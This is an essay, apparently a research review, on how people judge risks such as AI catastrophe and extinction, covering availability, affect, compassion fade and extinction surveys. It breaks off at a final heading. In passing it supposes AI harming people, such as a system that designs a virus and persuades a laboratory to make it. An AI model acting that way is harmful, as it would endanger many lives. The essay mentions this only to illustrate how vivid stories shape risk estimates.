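Heavy coverage of chatbots and rogue agents need not raise people's estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. If people judge the risk by deaths in their own circle, almost all of them will find that nobody they know has died because of AI. Pachur allows that coverage may change how concerned people are and what they want politicians to discuss, so the news could still matter for restraint even if it doesn't change their estimates.

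### The number of examples or the ease of finding them

People recalled the famous names more easily and also recalled more of them, so that experiment can't show whether people rely on the number of examples that come to mind or on how hard they are to recall.

In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the effect of how many examples people recall from the effect of how easily they recall them. They asked people to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate how assertive they were. Those who described twelve rated themselves as less assertive, even though they had recalled more examples. Presumably most people can think of six such occasions easily and then begin to struggle, and the participants took that difficulty as evidence that they were less assertive.

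*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2018) combined hundreds of results from experiments of this kind. On average the effect was real and moderate in size, though selective publication had probably inflated it. How easy people said the task felt explained only part of the effect, so something else also contributes.

For causes of death, the number of examples people recall seems to explain their estimates better than how easily the examples come to mind. Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, reports that when the German researchers compared the possible mechanisms, the number of deaths people could recall from their own circle predicted their estimates best. He then ran an experiment with 143 Americans and eleven risks, asking them to write down either two or eight people they knew of who had died from each risk. The typical estimate of the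 national toll was 30,000 after a request for eight and 25,000 after a request for two. If people judged by ease of recall, the request for eight should have lowered their estimates, because it was harder to meet.

The difference was small, however, and people came up with no example at all in 62.5% of cases. Someone who knows nobody who died of stomach cancer may conclude that it must be common if a researcher asks them for eight examples. Efendić partly intended this, because he wanted the request to hint at how many cases there were. He therefore showed that a hint about numbers can raise estimates, but not that memories do.

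This distinction matters to anyone trying to make a future danger credible. If people judge a risk by how many examples they can think of, more scenarios are better. But if they judge it by how easily examples come to mind, asking an audience to think of ten ways AI could kill them might backfire, because most people would run out after two or three.

### Feeling as a rival explanation

People might judge a danger by how it makes them feel, without searching for examples, and think it likely or serious if the feeling is bad. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) named this the affect heuristic in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. Their main evidence was that people's judgments of risk and benefit move in opposite directions. After reading that a technology such as nuclear power has large benefits, people tended to rate its risks as lower, even though they had learned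 nothing about the risks. A general liking for the technology would explain both judgments. Similarly, people who find a chatbot useful every day may think AI is less dangerous for that reason alone.

The availability and affect heuristics both predict that people will fear cancer and worry little about falls, so researchers have to measure both in the same study to tell their effects apart. In 2012, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann asked people how many deaths from various risks they knew of in their social circle and how each risk made them feel. According to Efendić, the number of deaths people recalled predicted their estimates of deaths from each risk better than their feelings did. But both recall and feelings predicted how much people thought it was worth spending to save one life from each risk.

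Memory helps people form beliefs about how many die from a given cause, which is a factual question. How much a death matters is closer to a question of sympathy, so someone might pay more to prevent a death by fire than a death by stroke without believing that fire kills more people.

Efendić tried to settle which heuristic causes which judgments by manipulating both. He asked people for two or eight examples, and showed some people a photograph of the danger, such as a car crash or a cancerous stomach. The photographs had no reliable effect on estimated deaths or on spending. But they also moved people's average feelings by only about one point on a 100-point scale, because people already felt bad about stomach cancer without seeing a picture of it, so the experiment couldn't show whether feelings affect these judgments. In a separate analysis, he found that people's reported feelings predicted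 what they would spend to save a life, while the number of deaths they recalled did not.

Ease of recall probably explains what people think will happen better than the affect heuristic does, but the affect heuristic quite possibly better explains what they want done about it. Support for restraint on AI may draw on both.

### When there is nothing to remember

Tversky and Kahneman argued that when people have no past cases to recall, they construct examples and judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can do so. The two researchers asked participants how many different committees of a given size ten people could form. There are as many committees of eight as of two, since every choice of two members leaves a group of eight. But participants' estimates fell as the committees got bigger. Five separate pairs are easy to picture, while committees of eight overlap so much that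 they are hard to tell apart.

Tversky and Kahneman extended the availability heuristic to one-off events such as a war or an election defeat. They suggested that people imagine stories leading from the present to the event. If several stories come to mind, or one is especially compelling, the event seems probable, and if none does, it seems impossible. None of their ten studies tested this idea, but they offered everyday illustrations. For example, they said that a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war makes such a war seem likelier for a while.

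They also expected the stories people imagine to be too simple, with only the most obvious things changing. In a related experiment, they gave people five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the typical answer was 512. People who saw the same numbers in descending order typically answered 2,250. The true answer is 40,320. People seem to do the first few steps and extrapolate, which makes them badly underestimate anything that grows faster and faster.

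The most direct test of imagination's effect is *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985). They told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as low energy, muscle aches and headaches. Others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students in each group also imagined having the illness in detail, while the rest only read about it. All the students then judged how likely they were to catch it.

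Students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness, while those who tried to imagine the unfamiliar ones thought it less likely than did students who had not tried to imagine anything. They apparently took their failure to picture the illness as a sign that they wouldn't get it. Schwarz and colleagues later found the same effect with assertiveness, though there the difficulty was in remembering the past rather than imagining the future.

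If this holds generally, warnings about AI in technical language could leave people less worried than before, because they may try and fail to picture a system pursuing a misaligned objective or humanity losing control. Using ordinary names might be enough to help. Efendić's list of risks includes "myocardial infarction", for which the typical estimate was 10,000 deaths a year, while the true figure was 111,777. If participants saw that term, some may not have realised it meant a heart attack.

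The parallel has weak points. This was one experiment with students, from a period in which many striking results came from small samples. The students were judging their own chance of catching something that the researchers said was already spreading, and few people would treat a doubtful forecast about the whole species in the same way. An AI catastrophe is also easier to picture than an inflamed liver because films have shown it, and the difficulty is that people may regard those images as fiction. Tversky and Kahneman thought that one compelling scenario tends to block others, so someone who pictures a robot army may have more trouble thinking of a less dramatic but more plausible route to catastrophe.

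A concrete story can make a risk seem larger than it is. An AI system that designs a virus and persuades a laboratory to make it is easier to picture than "AI causes mass death", but it can't be more probable, because it is only one way AI could cause mass death. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told. Using such a story to raise an audience's estimate of the risk corrects the estimate only if it was too low to begin with.

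### Too little fear and too much

Availability should make people neglect whatever they have not experienced. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains and called them "very much prisoners of their experience". The worst recent flood seemed to set the limit on the losses that they thought worth worrying about. (Whether people buy insurance after a flood, and whether governments act only after a disaster, is a separate body of evidence.)

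In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) reproduced something like this in the laboratory. Some people read the exact odds of two gambles and chose one. Others saw no odds, but could press buttons on a computer to sample the gambles' outcomes as many times as they liked before choosing. People who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who learned from experience chose as if rare outcomes were less likely.

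Part of the reason is that people often have no personal experience of rare events. Someone who samples a one-in-ten event ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing it. Someone who lives for fifty years with a disaster that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of striking each year has about a 60% chance of never living through it. Personal experience is no guide at all to the risk of human extinction, because nobody could remember an extinction, however likely it had been.

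It isn't clear which of these groups the public resembles when it thinks about AI. People who hear that some researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% are like the participants who read the odds, and may give a small probability too much weight. But many of them also use AI every day without disaster, which is like pressing the button and seeing nothing bad come up. Based on the experiment, we would expect frequent users for whom nothing has gone wrong to worry less than people who have only read the warnings.

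In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when an outcome is frightening enough, people focus on it and ignore its likelihood. He relies partly on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee. People would pay far more to avoid a near-certain loss of $20 than to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of it. When the threat was a painful but harmless electric shock, the amounts were much closer together. Sunstein worries that governments will respond to this kind of fear with expensive rules against tiny risks, especially after a vivid event. He also worries that people will spread the fear by talking about it, in what he and Timur Kuran call an availability cascade.

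A danger might get too little attention for decades and too much in the month after an incident, even if its probability never changes. Sunstein's complaint about probability neglect is harder to apply to extinction, where a one-in-a-thousand chance means millions of expected deaths, so people who worry about it are not obviously overreacting. But people who neglect probability would worry just as much about a one-in-a-billion chance, which is a million times smaller, and they would have no good way to choose between precautions against the two.

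## Why does concern grow more slowly than the number of deaths?

Hardly anyone feels ten times as strongly about a million deaths as about a hundred thousand. Most researchers accept that concern grows more slowly than the death toll, but they disagree about why, and about whether concern only levels off or at some point starts to fall.

### Slovic's four curves

Slovic draws four curves for the value of saving lives. Two show how people should value lives, with a straight line if every life counts equally and a line that bends upwards if very large losses count extra. The other two show how people actually value them. In one, value climbs steeply and then flattens. In the other, it peaks at a single life, starts to drop at two and collapses at some larger number.

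The formula v(N) = N^b roughly covers all four, where v(N) is the value of saving N lives and b sets how fast that value grows. The exponents in the table are illustrative, except for b = 1, which valuing every life equally requires.

| Curve | Exponent b | Value of saving 100 lives, if saving one is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value per life | 1 | 100 |
| Large losses count extra | 1.5 | 1,000 |
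| Flattening | 0.5 | 10 |
| Collapse | −0.1 | 0.63 |

With b = 0.5, concern is the square root of the number of lives. A toll of 10,000 produces 100 units of concern and a toll of a million produces 1,000, so 100 times as many deaths produce only 10 times the concern. Rescuing someone who is alone in danger is worth 1 unit, but rescuing an 88th person after 87 others adds only about 0.05.

The formula also shows why "compassion fade" is ambiguous. Concern per victim falls as the toll rises whenever b is below 1, but total concern falls only if b is below 0. With b = 0.5, each of 100 victims gets a tenth of the concern that a lone victim would get, but the 100 together get ten times as much. A study can therefore find fade per victim without finding anything close to Slovic's collapse in total concern.

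The flattening curve comes from research on the senses, and Slovic hypothesizes that people's feelings about deaths work in much the same way. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that people notice a small change in a weak stimulus but need a large change in a strong one. For example, a candle that is obvious in a dark room is hard to notice in a bright one. S. S. Stevens later showed that power functions describe such judgments well. In some studies of brightness the exponent is about 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

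*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) cites experiments that measured how large wars seemed to people, though not how much people cared about the deaths. Their judgments followed a power function of the death toll with an exponent of 0.32. The paper says that a war with nine times as many deaths therefore seemed about three times as large, but with that exponent it should seem only about twice as large. When the researchers gave the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, almost exactly proportional. The exponent therefore depends a great deal on how the numbers are presented.

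The flattening of concern matters most when a death toll is both huge and uncertain. Someone whose concern grows with the square root of deaths (b = 0.5), and who multiplies that concern by probability, would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion deaths as no worse than the certain loss of 8,000 lives, even though the expected toll is eight million.

Because concern grows more slowly as deaths rise, people should also be more willing to gamble with lives. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, asked students at the University of Oregon to choose between two plans for a derailed train that was leaking poisonous gas. One plan would kill either 40 or 60 people and the other would kill either 150 people or nobody, with equal odds in each case. The second plan kills 75 people on average and the first kills 50, but about half the students chose the second, and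 many explained that they liked the chance of no deaths. This choice fits a curve in which badness grows with the square root of the number of deaths, which gives the first plan an average badness of about 7.0 and the second about 6.1. Officials who reasoned this way might risk an enormous disaster rather than accept a smaller certain loss, for instance when restraint would delay a medicine.

### The same rescue in a larger disaster

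Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested whether a rescue seems less valuable when more people are in danger. They called this expected pattern psychophysical numbing, to distinguish it from Lifton's psychic numbing. They based their reasoning on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. If the perceived loss grows with the square root of the number of deaths (b = 0.5), an intervention that cuts deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 would look about eight times better than one that cuts them from 99,000 to 98,000.

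This only works if people think about the deaths that remain. If they count lives saved, starting from zero, both interventions should look the same because each saves 1,000 people.

In the summer of 1994, after more than a million Rwandans had fled to Zaire, researchers asked 54 students to imagine that they were officials in a small developing country and to compare aid programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would each provide enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these only with a roads programme and a jobs programme. On a scale from −6 to 6, where positive scores favoured the water programme, the small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20.

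In a second study, 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep 1,500 sick refugees alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and would have sent the plane 93% of the time for small camps and 59% for large ones. They also saw slightly more benefit in sending the plane to a camp that already had most of the water it needed.

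Students might have had sensible reasons for avoiding the large camp, such as the danger that a small supply of water would start a riot or that the people rescued would catch cholera again. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues reply that students would then have marked down the large camp most when it had hardly any water, and they did not. But students also read in the questionnaire that the plane would raise the share of water needs met from 5% to 50% in a small camp and from 5% to 7% in a large one. They could reasonably have concluded that the researchers thought these percentages mattered.

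A third study asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. About 65% asked for more lives when the disease killed more people. These students typically required 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000, so they were in effect willing to pay about $1,100 a life for the smaller disease and $100 a life for the larger one. A square-root curve predicts a requirement of about 46,000 for the larger disease, so their answers were closer to a fixed percentage of deaths than the curve predicts. Another 28% gave the same figure for every disease, typically only 100 lives, so the students who ignored the size of the problem placed the highest value on saving a life.

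The study of refugee camps and rival programmes has not replicated. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, tried to replicate the first two studies. According to FORRT's replication atlas entry for the original paper, *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, they ran the first study three times and got the opposite result each time, with people valuing the rescue more in the larger camp. The atlas records the outcome as mixed overall, which suggests that the study with the planes held up better. If so, one difference is that students in that study saw the percentages. People may respond to a proportion when they are shown one, without any general tendency to become less sensitive as a crisis grows.

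### One child or two

The refugee studies varied how many people would go unhelped, while Västfjäll and colleagues varied how many people a donor would help, starting with an increase from one to two. They gave Swedish students photographs and stories of Rokia, the girl from Mali in the charity experiments, a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or both children.

In the first study, 208 students said how much they would give, up to 70 kronor (roughly $10). They offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. In the second, 168 students who had just earned 70 kronor could donate any part of it. The gap was smaller with real money, at 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two. The paper reports this smaller gap as statistically significant, but only by counting differences in the predicted direction. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction,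 about one time in ten.

In another study, 107 students saw appeals for one, two and eight children and knew that one of their answers, picked at random, would cost them real money. They gave 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Sensors on their faces showed that the muscle that pulls the cheek back in a smile was most active when they looked at a single child, and much less active for two or eight. Activity in a frowning muscle did not reliably change. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that people give less as the number of children rises because they lose a pleasant feeling, probably a mixture of warmth towards the child and the satisfaction of helping.

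These results show a decline rather than just flattening, because students gave less in total to more children. But the falls in real donations were small, 12% from one child to two in one study and 14% from one to eight in the other. Västfjäll and colleagues propose, with an illustrative curve, that the decline eventually becomes a collapse, but they never tested more than eight children.

### Why feeling might fall behind the count

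The simplest explanation is diminishing sensitivity, meaning that people respond less and less to each extra death, but this mostly restates the finding and doesn't explain why they respond that way. Perceived brightness also grows more slowly than the intensity of light, but the comparison doesn't settle the question, because we sense light through receptors in the eye and have no such receptors for deaths.

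Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara suggested in 2009 that the curve arises because people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember. Accidents that kill a few people are far more common than disasters that kill thousands, so a rise from 5 to 50 deaths passes many remembered tolls, while a rise from 50,000 to 50,045 passes almost none. When the researchers changed the tolls people had recently seen, people's choices about risks to life changed too. People were also less inclined to gamble with lives in countries where disasters with many deaths are more frequent.

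This theory implies that someone who judged purely by rank would find a disaster that killed a hundred million people about as bad as one that killed eight billion. Hardly anyone remembers an event that killed even a hundred million, so both tolls would rank above everything in memory.

Other researchers think limited attention is the main constraint. Västfjäll and colleagues cite experiments by Dickert and Slovic in which people felt more sympathy for a child they were looking at than for one they had to remember, and less when other children were in view. Kogut and Ritov propose a closely related idea, that one person makes a more coherent impression than a group. If they are right, a group that seems like a single unit should attract as much help as one child.

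Västfjäll and colleagues tested this with 131 students and imaginary money. Students offered an average of 31.8 kronor for one child and 20.0 for eight unrelated children in separate photographs. They offered 32.1 when the same eight children appeared in one photograph and were described as a family. But each group had only about 26 students, and students rated the family of eight as needier than the eight unrelated children. A household with eight hungry children probably is needier, and that alone may explain the larger offers.

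In *Escaping Affect* (2011), Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed an explanation closer to Lifton's original idea. They argued that a crowd of victims could arouse strong feeling, but people expect this to be painful and expensive, so they suppress the feeling in advance. They first showed that students thought it would cost more to help eight children from Darfur than one. They then told 120 students that they would later have to say how they felt about the children, and told some of them that they would also have to say how much they would give. Students who did not expect a request for money felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Among those who did expect it, the pattern seemed to reverse.

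Students who expected to be asked to help reported reliably less compassion for eight children than students who didn't expect a request. Those who expected a request also reported slightly less compassion for eight children than for one, but that difference could easily have been due to chance, so the evidence for a reversal is weak.

In a second experiment, 60 students looked at one, four or eight children for a minute while moving a slider to show how upset they were. Only those who said they were good at controlling their emotions were less upset by larger groups, and the gap between them and the others became clear after about thirty seconds. The good regulators never started out more upset by the larger groups, which Cameron and Payne take as a sign that they prevented the feeling rather than suppressed it. But only about twenty students saw each group size, counting good and bad regulators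 together. The good regulators also tended to be more upset overall, which is odd if they were holding their feelings down. In a third experiment, students told to damp their emotions felt less for larger groups, while students told to let themselves feel did not.

A much larger repeat of the first experiment did not reproduce its result. Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, recruited 1,177 Americans online and used the original text and pictures. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been warned of a request for money. They were also in a worse mood after seeing eight. The warning barely changed expectations. About 67% of people who had been warned expected a request, compared with 59% of those who had not, presumably because photographs of suffering children usually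 come with one. Grouping people by what they actually expected did not change the result.

The failure counts more against Cameron and Payne's first experiment than against their idea, since people who all expect to be asked to donate may all dampen their feelings a little. Slovic and Västfjäll, who co-wrote the critique, think the capacity for feeling is limited. The new data don't support that view either, because a limited capacity should also have produced less compassion for eight children, and people felt more.

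The remaining explanation is that people think their help will do less good when the need is greater, as readers of the famine figures may have done. The evidence for this from single experiments is weak. Västfjäll and colleagues found that students thought a donation slightly more likely to make a real difference to one child than to two, but this did not account for the difference in giving. Cameron and Payne found no difference in how useful students thought their help would be.

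Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many?*, combined 41 studies with 95 samples and 13,259 people. On average, people were less willing to help larger groups and gave them less help. They also expected to feel less good about helping a larger group and thought their help would have less impact. These two beliefs explained the drop in helping better than empathy did, and Butts and colleagues found no significant effect of group size on empathy.

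This suggests that people feel about as sorry for many victims as for one but find helping them less rewarding and less useful. That fits poorly with the popular version of psychic numbing, in which people help less because they feel less for the victims. This explanation fits the facial muscle measurements of the Swedish students quite well, since smiling is more plausibly a sign of expecting to feel good about a gift than of sympathy for a starving child. The belief that helping is less useful might also be correct for a donor who cares about solving a problem, because a small gift solves a smaller share of a large one.

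### Flattening or collapse?

The pooled results suggest that total help falls as the number of victims rises. If so, b is below 0 and the collapse Slovic describes has some support. But a reliable average effect can still be tiny, as it was in the pooled studies of identified victims. Selective publication may have exaggerated the average here too, because the samples have only about 140 people each on average, and a sample of that size split in two can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

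Larger studies mostly find no fall in concern as the number of victims rises. Hagman and colleagues found more compassion for eight children and no reliable difference in hypothetical donations. Majumder and colleagues' replication found almost no difference in the amounts offered. Hagman and colleagues also list studies by Dickert et al. (2016) and Hart et al. (2018) that found no difference between one victim and several, and one by Wiss et al. (2015) in which people gave slightly more to the larger group.

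When the number of children rises from one to eight, the formula gives a b of about −0.08 for the Swedish students' real donations and almost exactly 0 for Majumder and colleagues' results. For small gifts to small groups, then, donations stay nearly flat or perhaps fall slightly as the number of victims rises, so "collapse" is the wrong word.

Responses also stay flat at much larger numbers. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Desvousges and others in which people would pay about the same to save 2,000 migrating birds as to save 200,000. A flat response to a hundredfold difference is a serious failure if the money is supposed to express how much the birds matter, but it isn't evidence that people care less about 200,000 birds than about 2,000.

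Their own experiments suggest that this depends on who is answering. They told 181 students that a hurricane had destroyed the breeding platforms of a population of wood storks, and that local groups wanted to replace 450 of the platforms. Students who did not call themselves environmentalists offered $14.46 on average if the population was 1,100 birds and $9.49 if it was 25,000. Environmentalists offered $18.08 and $19.00. A second study, which compared an appeal for one named polar bear with an appeal for all polar bears, had a similar result. The first study included only 57 environmentalists, so it could have missed a modest effect among them. But the result agrees with that of Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, whose most demanding defenders of life were also the least sensitive to proportions. People who already care about a problem may have a settled view of how much it matters, while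 everyone else has to form one from whatever the question mentions.

Evidence from outside the laboratory doesn't support collapse either, but it is harder to interpret. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* contrasts the drowning of Alan Kurdi in September 2015, after which daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold, with the drowning of 700 refugees in May 2016, which got much less coverage and moved few politicians. But the two events differed in more than the number of deaths. The 700 died nine months later, after the public had seen many reports of drownings, and there was no photograph like Kurdi's.

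Some very large disasters attract a lot of help. Slovic reports that private donations after the 2004 tsunami in South Asia exceeded $1 billion, and Västfjäll and colleagues put the figure for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 at more than $4 billion. They point out that these were sudden events with extensive, vivid coverage, and that $4 billion is small beside economic losses of more than $250 billion. That is true, but it shows concern growing more slowly as disasters get larger, rather than collapsing, which would mean that Katrina raised less than a much smaller disaster.

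Terrorism offers a better test because pollsters were already asking questions when the attacks happened. *Do Terrorists Get the Attention They Want?* compares Europeans interviewed in the few days before and after attacks. After attacks with many deaths, people were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to call terrorism an important issue for their country. Attacks with few deaths had little effect, if any. The analysis uses the logarithm of the death toll, which assumes that each further death matters less when the toll is already high, so it can't show that concern grows this way. There were also few attacks to compare. But the results suggest that the salience of terrorism rises with the number of deaths over the range that Europeans have experienced, and poll answers are much closer to politics than five-dollar gifts are.

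The flattening curve is therefore a reasonable description of how people judge death tolls, while the collapsing curve is a conjecture that a handful of small studies support and most large ones contradict. The rate of flattening also varies. The exponent seems to be near 0 for small donations, around a third for the apparent size of wars, and nearly 1 when the same wars are described in deaths per day. These figures are weak evidence of how people would value tolls in the billions.

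### Judging options side by side

Much of the numbing disappears when people can compare a small disaster directly with a large one. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues first asked students how many lives each of three treatments must save, then told them how many each would save and asked them to rank the treatments. One would save 10,000 of the 15,000 people who died of its disease each year, another 15,000 of 160,000, and the last 20,000 of 290,000. This time a majority ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% ranked them by the proportion. Slovic reports that when Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between giving to one of eight sick children and giving to the other seven, 69% chose the seven.

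The usual explanation is that a number such as 4,500 means little by itself. Most people don't know whether saving 4,500 refugees is a lot for an aid programme, so they look for something easier to judge, such as a percentage, which everyone knows stops at 100. In one of Slovic's studies, students gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98% of 150 lives than to one that would save 150 lives. Even saving 85% of 150 lives got more support than saving all of them. Each student saw only one version, and 98% is obviously close to perfect, whereas "150 lives" is only vaguely good. Nobody who saw the two together would prefer to save 147 people rather than 150, because they could judge each option against the other.

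Comparison also invites people to apply a principle. When asked about one child, people consult their feelings, which have no numerical scale. When asked to choose between one child and seven, they can see that the two groups differ only in number, and most think that number should count. This is a good reason to trust side-by-side answers as a guide to what people believe on reflection. However, a side-by-side question also makes the respectable answer obvious, so people may give it without meaning to act on it.

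Some people still prefer to help the smaller camp when they compare the two options directly. At the end of the first refugee study, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked students whether it was better to save 4,500 lives in the smaller camp or in the larger. Nearly all of them had just agreed that both programmes would save the same number, but 44% chose the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger. Some people apparently believe that solving most of a small problem is better than making a start on a large one.

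Politicians and voters seldom compare disasters. A parliament debates flood defences one month and pandemic stockpiles another, and voters usually hear about each danger alone. Salience polls, which ask for the country's most important problem, are a partial exception because they make people weigh one danger against others. In theory, the number of possible deaths should affect those answers more than it affects whether people say a danger worries them. But people compare much more than death tolls when they rank problems, including how likely each danger seems and whether it has already hurt anyone they know.

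## Do people treat the death of everyone as a special case?

If concern only flattens as a death toll rises, people would see human extinction as slightly worse than a disaster that spares a few people. Many philosophers think extinction is a different kind of loss, because it also rules out everyone who would have lived afterwards. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody will agree that peace is best and the death of everyone is worst, but Parfit asked which of the two gaps is bigger. He expected most people to choose the gap between peace and the 99% war, while he chose the gap between the 99% war and the death of everyone.

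### The last fifth

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to 1,251 British people. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem plausible. Of those who saw the basic version, 83% ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst. When asked which difference in badness was greater, only 23% of this group chose the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers describe this minority as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

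The majority's answer doesn't show that they are numb. Out of eight billion people, the first gap is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so anyone who values every living person equally and thinks only of them should choose the first gap. Someone whose concern for each additional death shrinks as the toll rises would choose it too. No plausible way of weighting deaths produces the minority's answer (on the power function, b would have to be above 3), so they must be counting something besides the people who die.

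Other participants saw one of four altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile and killed nobody. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from the death of 80% but would have no future after the death of 100%. In the last, any survivors' descendants would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

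| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the future | 50% | 39% |
| Perfect future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the immediate deaths, which are nearly as numerous when 80% of people die as when everyone does. The loss of the species is easier to see when the victims are zebras, or when people are sterilized and nobody dies. This explanation is plausible, but the sterilization result was not statistically significant in the United States, and people may also be more used to thinking of animals as species to conserve.

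The researchers also conclude that people neglect the long-term future unless someone mentions it. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still chose the first gap after reading a reminder about the future, so forgetfulness can't be the whole explanation. Some people may not count lives that have not begun. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the researchers asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the neutral midpoint.

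Much of the philosophical case depends on whether future lives count. Schubert and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity's future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives, more than a million times the number of people alive now. If those lives count fully, the difference between 80% and 100% of people dying is far greater than the difference between none and 80%. If creating happy people is neither good nor bad, extinction is terrible mainly because of whom it kills, and the majority's answer was reasonable. An experiment that shows which view people hold can't settle which is right.

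The version with the perfect future shows what people think once they accept a very optimistic premise. Participants in the American survey expected the future to be only about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Participants who read the last version were also told that all human knowledge and culture would be lost, and some may have responded to that.

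Schubert and colleagues surveyed 71 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking in the basic version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that this judgment may motivate people to take up the cause. But taking up the cause could easily lead people to the judgment instead, since the respondents were recruited from an effective altruism newsletter and groups devoted to extinction risk, where Parfit's argument is well known. People who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were slightly more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The paper gives an odds ratio of 1.6 for the British sample, but the coefficient beside it suggests this is a misprint for 1.16.

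### Sixth out of eight

People can think extinction is terrible and still want governments to put other issues, such as healthcare, first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and about 63% agreed. But when the researchers asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

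The average doesn't show how much people disagreed about extinction. Its rankings were by far the most varied of the eight, with a standard deviation of 2.73. Random ranking would have given about 2.3, so many people must have put extinction near the top or bottom.

In the refugee and disease studies, comparing options side by side made people pay more attention to the number of lives. Here, comparison seems to have made people give lower priority to extinction, the outcome with the largest possible death toll. One difference is that poverty and illness are already hurting people, while extinction may never happen. The typical American in Coleman and colleagues' first survey put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 5%, and thought it would have to be 30% to deserve top priority. The typical answers of 143 people in China were 15% and 40%.

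These answers are hard to defend by counting expected deaths. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, or four million a year over the century. But the best use of money also depends on how much it would reduce each problem, which the surveys hardly measured. About 92% of Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. On a seven-point scale of who could make a meaningful difference, they rated governments at 5.8 and typical citizens at 3.0. Someone could consistently believe that governments can reduce the risk of extinction and that the same billion dollars would do more good in hospitals.

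Two experiments tried to change people's priorities. In the first, 1,000 Americans said how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Answering about the city first lowered the typical threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Judged by expected deaths, this is a small adjustment. The world has 8,000 times as many people as the city, so anyone who would make the city the top priority at a 10% risk should do the same for the world at about one in 80,000.

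Even so, the lower threshold made no reliable difference to how people divided resources between preventing extinction and five ordinary goals. In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants had a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying probabilities by consequences. Most of them learned the method, but their priorities were almost identical to those of people who had no lesson. Their typical estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had no lesson. Perhaps people estimate a probability more carefully when they know they will have to use it in a calculation.

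Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities are relatively fixed, so changing a belief about the odds has little effect on them. But on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive scores favour preventing extinction, participants averaged about 0.6 in the first experiment and −0.7 in the second, two months later. This difference, possibly due to the order of the questions or the mix of participants, raises a doubt about how fixed the priorities are. The surveys date from 2022 to 2024 and asked about extinction from any cause, so they are weak evidence of how people would rank a particular danger today.

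### Why survival multiplies

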